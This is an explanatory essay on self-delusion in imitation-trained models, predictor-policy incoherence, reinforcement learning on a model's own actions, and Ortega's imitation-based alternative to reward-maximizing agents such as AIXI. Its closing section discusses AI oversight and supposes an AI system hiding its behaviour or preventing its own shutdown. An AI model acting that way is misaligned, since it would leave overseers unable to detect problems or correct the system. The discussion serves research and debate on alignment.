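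Latching doesn't always happen. Swamy and colleagues find that a learner can cope with a wider range of noise in its observations when it learns from recordings of a noisier expert. In the five-armed bandit, failures raised the learner's confidence because a pull was stronger evidence for an arm than a missing reward was against it. If the expert had chosen the best arm less than three times as often as each of the others, every failure would have lowered the learner's confidence.

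Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the general rule that the delusion is larger when more of the evidence about the hidden variable comes from the expert's choices and less from the environment. In their example, human drivers who have heard the forecast slow down for ice they can't see. A self-driving car that learned from them without the forecast could conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice.

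They also prove that recordings can be enough under strong conditions. The hidden variable must stay constant within each recording, there must be infinitely many recordings of infinite length, and every combination of state and action must keep recurring in each. A learner can then count how the environment responded and what the expert did in each recording. When it acts, it can apply the Bayesian control rule, treating each recording as a mode and giving more weight to recordings whose environments respond like its own.

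No real collection meets these conditions, so their practical method adds another source of data. The learner explores the environment and trains a second network to infer the hidden variable from the responses. That network then fills in the missing variable in the expert's recordings. The method did better than plain copying in their control problems. It needs access to the environment but not an expert on call. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats both groups' problems as special cases of a problem in which the hidden information may also change during an episode. In 2026, Ortega returned to the conditions for learning from demonstrations.

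### Underrating one's own next move

A predictor can also act badly when nothing about the world is hidden, because it is wrong about who will make the later moves. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this *predictor-policy incoherence* and illustrates it with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

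Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and a user then conditions it on winning. One player in eight wins by playing three diamonds, and one in four wins after opening with a heart. Two thirds of the winners therefore opened with a heart, so the model opens with a heart two thirds of the time. If it opened with a diamond, it would always play the other two, but its chance of opening with a diamond is based on how often the average player would have done so.

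Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this step by step. The probability of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, because the games in the data now come from a player that follows its opening with the moves needed to win. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to an optimal policy in any finite problem that ends in a win or a loss, provided the first model gives every action a nonzero probability.

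The experiments support only part of this. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) was trained on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then played against a random opponent, conditioned on winning. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth 1/2, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games. The measured incoherence was about the same at the end as at the start. This is consistent with the theorem, which only guarantees that incoherence vanishes in the limit.

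One test of self-delusion used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings never changed, and the other five were random in every game. The experts in the training data knew all 15. A model trained on their games learned that the lock opens once an expert has finished flipping switches, and it predicted the same after its own guesses.

| Padlock model | Gap between predicted and true chance that the lock is open | Games solved |
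| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on expert games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Retrained on its own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Trained on random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the delusion but hardly changed the success rate. The model became much better at predicting whether it had opened the lock, but it gained no information about the five hidden settings. Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers might deliberately leave such flaws in a model to limit what it can do as an agent.

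### Models that see their own errors

These experiments use small networks and hidden variables that the researchers chose. Nobody knows which hidden variables a large language model infers, so a failure that looks like self-delusion may have another cause.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, and asked for a running total as new words arrived. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The score only counted whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an old mistake carried forward can't explain the drop. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after a history without errors, got worse as the errors increased.

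The prompt included the dictionary, so nothing about the sums was hidden. If there is a latent variable here, it is the writer. A model that predicts text may infer from a page of wrong sums that the writer is careless, and so produce more wrong sums. Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation. This is closer to predictor-policy incoherence than to the menu example. The inference may be correct, since a system that has made many mistakes will probably make more, but the harm comes from using that prediction to choose the next answer.

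They also read records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures followed a similar pattern. They based these figures on their own judgement of other people's annotations.

A test of self-delusion in the strict sense would need a fact that a person knows and the model doesn't. The test would present the same statement once as the person's and once as the model's own, and a model that follows Ortega's rule would update only on the person's. The recent experiments come close to this design but don't carry it out.

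Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a "yes" or "no" into the model's own turn and measured how this changed its answer to a second question about the same subject. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport, and the second whether it is mainly a hobby. The inserted answer affected the second in all 22 open-weight models, but not always in the same direction. In one model, a "yes" made a second "yes" more likely for 12% of question pairs when the prompt described an opinion survey, and for 81% when it described a helpful assistant. Armstrong didn't compare these results with the effect of answers from another speaker. The survey prompt asks the model to play a randomly selected adult, who has no opinions until the model supplies them. Staying consistent with the first answer is not a delusion in that case, just as a player may trust a box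 if the host fills it after the choice.

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models continued radio dialogues either from their own earlier messages or from the correct ones. Under light prompts, both histories gave equally good results. Under one over-specified prompt, the dialogues that models continued from their own messages went wrong within ten turns and never recovered. Even there, the correct history had the further advantage of giving the models good examples to copy.

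Some failures do not depend on a model's past actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, placed a model in a small maze and showed it the full map at each step, with no record of its earlier moves. It still chose bad moves. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

### Reinforcement learning on a model's own actions

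In 2021, Ortega and colleagues wrote that purposeful adaptive behaviour had largely eluded sequence models. Agents based on language models now complete long software tasks, many of them after reinforcement learning on their own trajectories. The 2021 argument concerns models that learn only to predict other people's actions, so the success of these agents doesn't refute it. In reinforcement learning, the model acts without knowing the hidden facts, observes the consequences and receives a reward. The histories it learns from therefore contain its own uninformed guesses, as they do in counterfactual teaching. If the model relies too much on those guesses, it receives less reward, and training makes it rely on them less. Software is also a favourable case because a failed test quickly exposes a wrong assumption about the code.

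Sinha and colleagues found a result that fits this account. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected by errors in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But these models also worked out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning, and their reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers. Either difference could explain the result. Hiding most of the history from models without this training also reduced the problem, while asking models to check their earlier answers didn't reliably solve it.

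Training corrects the delusion only where the reward penalizes it. If a grader can't tell a lucky guess from knowledge, or scores a confident answer higher than an honest "I don't know", training won't necessarily remove the delusion and may reinforce it. The correction also isn't guaranteed to extend to hidden variables that never mattered during training. And as in the padlock example, a model that no longer treats its guesses as evidence still lacks the facts it was guessing at.

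Reinforcement learning also changes the model's objective. Counterfactual teaching keeps the expert's behaviour as the standard, so it needs an expert who can say what the right action would have been. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert, but someone has to specify a reward that defines success.

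## Imitation instead of reward as the basis of agency

Most mathematical work on general agents begins with reward. The agent receives a number at every step, and its purpose is defined as maximizing the total. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the purest theory of this kind. In his March 2026 report, *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega proposes imitation as an alternative. Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg co-authored the 2021 report about self-delusion with Ortega, so the disagreement is much more about an agent's purpose than about how it should learn.

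### The case for reward

AIXI is an idealised agent whose only assumption about its environment is that some computer program could simulate it. It learns by Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. This method gives every program that could be producing the data a starting probability that halves with each extra bit of length, so a 100-bit program starts at 2^-100. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the programs that predict well. AIXI applies this method to programs that respond to its actions and produce rewards, and it chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward.

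*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, explains that AIXI is optimal on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Other agents can get more reward in a particular environment, but none has a higher average. Legg and Hutter had already defined an agent's intelligence as this average, so AIXI has the highest possible score.

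The definition covers every task that a program can score. It needs no separate rule for curiosity, since AIXI explores whenever it expects the information gained to increase its total reward. It also measures agents by their results, so an agent can score higher than anyone who might have taught it.

It also does not depend on one design. AIXI plans with a model of its environment, as did all other agents with comparable guarantees before AIQI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent with no such model. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each available action, based on what followed its earlier choices. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a small share of moves that it makes at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can eventually come within any chosen margin of the best achievable reward, provided its hypotheses include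 the true pattern of its own future rewards. AIXI, like every agent that never acts at random, lacks this guarantee for small margins.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. No computer can run AIXI, AIXI can't represent itself as part of its environment, and an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for the one we live in. Someone must also choose how much less distant rewards count than immediate ones, and for endless tasks no choice is uniquely correct.

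Ortega objects that the agent's purpose comes from outside the theory. Somebody has to specify a reward, and everything else in the agent serves it. Yet people learn much of what they know how to do from others without receiving a score, as when children learn when to apologise or drivers in a new country learn how the locals merge.

### A learner in the chef's kitchen

Ortega's version of the report for general readers uses a learner who cooks beside a chef as its main example. Sometimes the chef makes the next move and sometimes he leaves it to the learner, who can't tell in advance who will make it. The learner smells and tastes the food, sees it brown, and gets corrections from the chef. The learner picks up *schemas*, reusable rules for what to do in a kind of situation, and can apply them to dishes the chef never demonstrated.

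The formal theory starts with Solomonoff's programs, but here each program generates a whole interaction, with the cook's moves and the kitchen's responses in a single stream of symbols. AIXI's programs generate only the responses.

Since these programs also predict actions, the agent avoids self-delusion by applying the Bayesian control rule to programs instead of operation modes. For example, a learner who adds salt on a whim learns from how the food tastes, but not from the decision to add salt.

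Two programs can make the same predictions about every smell and taste but specify different actions for the cook, so the kitchen's responses can never distinguish them. In Ortega and Braun's earlier work, the designer paired each environment with a suitable expert, so an agent that learned about its environment also learned how to act. Nobody has done this pairing for a mixture of all programs.

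Ortega closes the gap with a *gate*, a rule that decides whether the agent or the world writes next. When the world writes a move of the kind the agent might have had to make, such as the chef deglazing a pan, Ortega calls it a *third-party action*. The agent observes it, so it counts as evidence. When the agent gets the turn, the move the chef would have made is the *counterfactual action*. It never happens, but it is well defined because the world follows a fixed rule and could have kept writing by it. Ortega measures the agent's own move against this counterfactual action.

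The gate must not reveal whose turn is next. Ortega illustrates this with a list of questions and answers in which the last answer is missing. If each answer came after a label, either "watch" or "answer", a learner could learn to predict everything that follows "watch" and still not know what to do after "answer". Its own earlier answers wouldn't help, since they aren't evidence. A learner that can't see the label has to use the same rule in both cases.

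### A finite budget of errors

In Ortega's main theorem, a coin decides who makes each move. The agent gets the turn with probability ρ, which may depend on what has happened so far. Given that history, the coin must be independent of what the world would write next. The theorem states that

Σ_t E[D_t] ≤ r · C, with C = −ln w.

D_t is the relative entropy, in natural logarithms, between the world's probabilities for the counterfactual action and the agent's probabilities for its own action. The weight w is the prior weight of the program that matches the world, and r is an upper bound on ρ/(1 − ρ), the odds that the agent gets the turn.

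The proof first bounds how much worse the mixture can predict than the true program. The mixture contains the true program with weight w, so the probability it gives to the world's output is at least w times the probability the true program gives. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log-loss can exceed the true program's by at most −ln w, however long the interaction lasts. The chef's demonstrations are part of the world's output, so the same bound limits the expected excess loss from predicting them badly.

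The coin toss extends this limit to the learner's own turns. The learner makes its prediction before the coin lands, so its expected error on that turn is the same whoever gets to act. With a fair coin, its expected errors therefore add up to the same total on its own turns as on the chef's. If the learner takes nine turns in ten, the total on its own turns is nine times the total on the chef's.

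If the world's program has a prior weight of 2^-100, the budget is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If there is exactly one move the world would make at each step, the agent picks a different one with probability at most D_t. With a fair coin, the expected number of mismatches over an endless interaction is therefore at most about 69. If the agent acts 90% of the time, the limit is about 624.

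If the chef sometimes varies his moves, a single mismatch isn't necessarily an error. Ortega instead bounds how often the agent's probability for some event differs from the world's by more than a margin ε. The expected number of such occasions is at most r · C / (2ε²). This bound is about 3,500 for the same world with a fair coin and a margin of 0.1.

The limit grows with the length of the program and with the agent's share of the turns:

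| Length of the world's program | Agent takes half the turns | 90% of the turns | 99% of the turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 bits | 69 | 624 | 6,862 |
| 1 million bits | 693,147 | 6.2 million | 68.6 million |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and a program for a kitchen with a chef in it would be much longer. These figures are upper bounds, so the agent may do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner could finish a cooking course with few mistakes. It also doesn't bound when the mistakes occur, and it counts them all equally, even one that burns down the kitchen. The learner's errors also change the standard it is judged by. After it ruins a sauce, the target is whatever the chef would do next with a ruined sauce.

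The theorem also requires the chef to keep taking over at some minimum rate, even once the learner is advanced. As demonstrations become rarer, r grows, and if their share falls towards zero, the theorem gives no finite limit. This fits badly with Ortega's account of development, in which teachers reduce their support as the learner advances.

### When demonstrations do not carry over

Ortega names two ways in which the link between watching and acting can fail. One is selection bias, which arises when the chef decides which steps to hand over based on something the learner can't see. The demonstrations are then no longer typical of the moves the learner has to make. The chef can hand over hard steps more often without causing this bias, as long as the learner can see that they are hard and the chef sometimes does them himself.

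The other is a cue that reveals whose turn it is. Chat models use role markers to show where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins. Neither version of Ortega's report discusses these markers, but his conditions suggest when they would do harm. If developers train a model on replies that people wrote, those replies follow the same marker that later precedes the model's own. The marker then shows that a reply is due but not who will write it, so what the model learned from people's replies can carry over to its own. Most web text has no such marker, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that what a model learned there, such as how doctors answer patients, will govern what it writes as an assistant.

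In practice a great deal carries over, so Ortega's condition can't be necessary for learning of this kind. A live conversation also departs from the theorem in a more basic way, because the model writes every assistant turn and none of them contains a demonstration. The user's corrections are still evidence, but the theorem's limit doesn't apply.

The agent is also as uncomputable as AIXI. Ortega notes that for any agent a computer can run, some computable interaction defeats it. The length of an agent that copes with every program up to n bits long must grow at least in proportion to n.

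Real systems can only approximate the ideal mixture, and Suwandi shows how much worse an approximation can be. He compares an ideal mixture of environments with a trained model whose average loss is slightly higher, by η bits per training episode. In an environment with prior weight w, the ideal mixture's total error is at most a multiple of log(1/w). The trained model's bound has an extra term proportional to η/w, because a model can be badly wrong about a rare environment while barely raising its average loss. For a weight of 2^-100 and an excess loss of a millionth of a bit, η/w is about 10^24, so the bound is too large to be useful.

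Suwandi proves that errors of this order do occur for infinitely many environments, and that they grow further if the agent takes actions that were rare in training. Rare actions don't add to the error if the model receives nothing that distinguishes one environment from another before it predicts. His results concern predictions of the world's responses, but an approximate imitator would probably have a similar problem with demonstrations, and Ortega's budget of 69 nats might then no longer hold.

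Approximation creates a further difficulty for reward maximisers. Suwandi points out that a planner looks for actions with high predicted reward, which leads it towards actions whose reward its model overestimates. An imitator doesn't search for high predicted reward, so it isn't led towards its model's errors in this way.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to Ortega's report. Suwandi's October paper on a related topic doesn't cite it.

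### Reward as one schema among many

Ortega extends the theorem to any computable rule that turns prompts into responses. He constructs a world in which every prompt keeps recurring and new ones keep appearing. If the rule allows only one response to each prompt, the agent makes finitely many mistakes, so it must eventually answer new prompts correctly the first time it sees them, which it couldn't do just by memorising earlier answers.

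He then divides the prompts into kinds, each with its own rule. One kind might describe a decision problem with rewards, and the rule would return the optimal plan. Others might contain a written constitution that the response must obey, or describe a social situation that calls for an apology. The agent learns both the rules and when each one applies. It maximises reward when the situation requires that and it has learned from the world how to do so.

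The last condition is demanding because the world has to produce optimal plans before the agent can learn to imitate them. Reward can lead an agent to a move that no teacher knows, whereas Ortega's guarantee only brings the agent close to what the world would have done. A defender of imitation can answer that a learner may copy a method as well as its results. Someone who learns from a scientist how to run experiments can discover things the scientist never knew. The guarantee would cover this if the method is computable and the world keeps demonstrating it.

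A defender of reward can also reverse Ortega's argument by treating imitation as one reward among many, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it does what the chef would have done. This agent would sometimes behave differently from Ortega's. If the chef uses parsley 60% of the time and chives otherwise, Ortega's agent learns to do the same, whereas the agent rewarded for matches uses parsley every time. But each approach can represent so much of the other that imitation isn't more fundamental just because it can represent reward.

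The choice between reward and imitation depends largely on what people can supply. A reward has to remain a good measure of success while an agent works to increase it. Imitation requires people to give demonstrations at moments the agent can't predict. Cooking a dish is easier to demonstrate than to score by a written rule, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof that nobody could have demonstrated.

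Ortega has shown that purposeful behaviour can be defined coherently without reward. He explicitly doesn't claim that his agent would be safe, or that it would earn as much reward as one designed to maximise reward.

### Values that nobody fixes in advance

If reward defines an agent's purpose, its designers have to get the reward right. On Ortega's account, the agent has no central objective that they could get wrong, but this also means they can't set its values in one place. The agent's values are the schemas it has learned, which designers influence through the demonstrations they provide and the situations in which they provide them. The theorem applies equally to good and bad teachers, so an agent trained by a poisoner would learn to poison people.

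Ortega's undated essay *Beyond Alignment* also argues against relying on built-in values, for reasons that don't depend on the theorem. He compares general AI to stem cells. They can turn into almost any tissue but can also cause cancer, so the body keeps few of them and regulates them closely. A very adaptable system can reinterpret its goals in new situations, and no list of permitted and forbidden behaviour will anticipate every situation. People also disagree about values, and Ortega finds something almost authoritarian in a small group of designers choosing them for everyone.

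Ortega would rather manage AI the way societies manage people, with institutions that expect some misbehaviour. Developers would stress-test systems before release and monitor them afterwards. Regulators would judge outcomes instead of prescribing how a system works inside, and advanced systems would have a shutdown mechanism like the circuit breakers that pause trading on stock exchanges. He would treat AI systems as dependents, much like children, and hold the people who build and run them personally responsible, without the protection of limited liability. This moves the emphasis from specification to robustness and assurance, in the terms of his 2018 post for DeepMind.

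Ortega expects critics to call this approach reactive, and replies that "being reactive is only a sin if you react too slowly". A more serious objection is that people may not notice the problems they need to react to. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that isn't a response to Ortega, argues that people can't reliably oversee a system smarter than they are, because its actions may be too complex to understand and the problems too subtle to catch. According to the essay, this hadn't yet happened with the models of the time. Reviewers sometimes needed a model's help with long records, but only because of their length.

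Ortega's comparisons with cars and medicines don't answer this objection. Investigators can study a crash or a side effect and order a recall, and neither the car nor the drug tries to mislead them. A stock exchange's circuit breaker works partly because share prices don't try to disable it. If an AI system could hide its behaviour or prevent its own shutdown, oversight would work only if its developers had built in a disposition not to do either.
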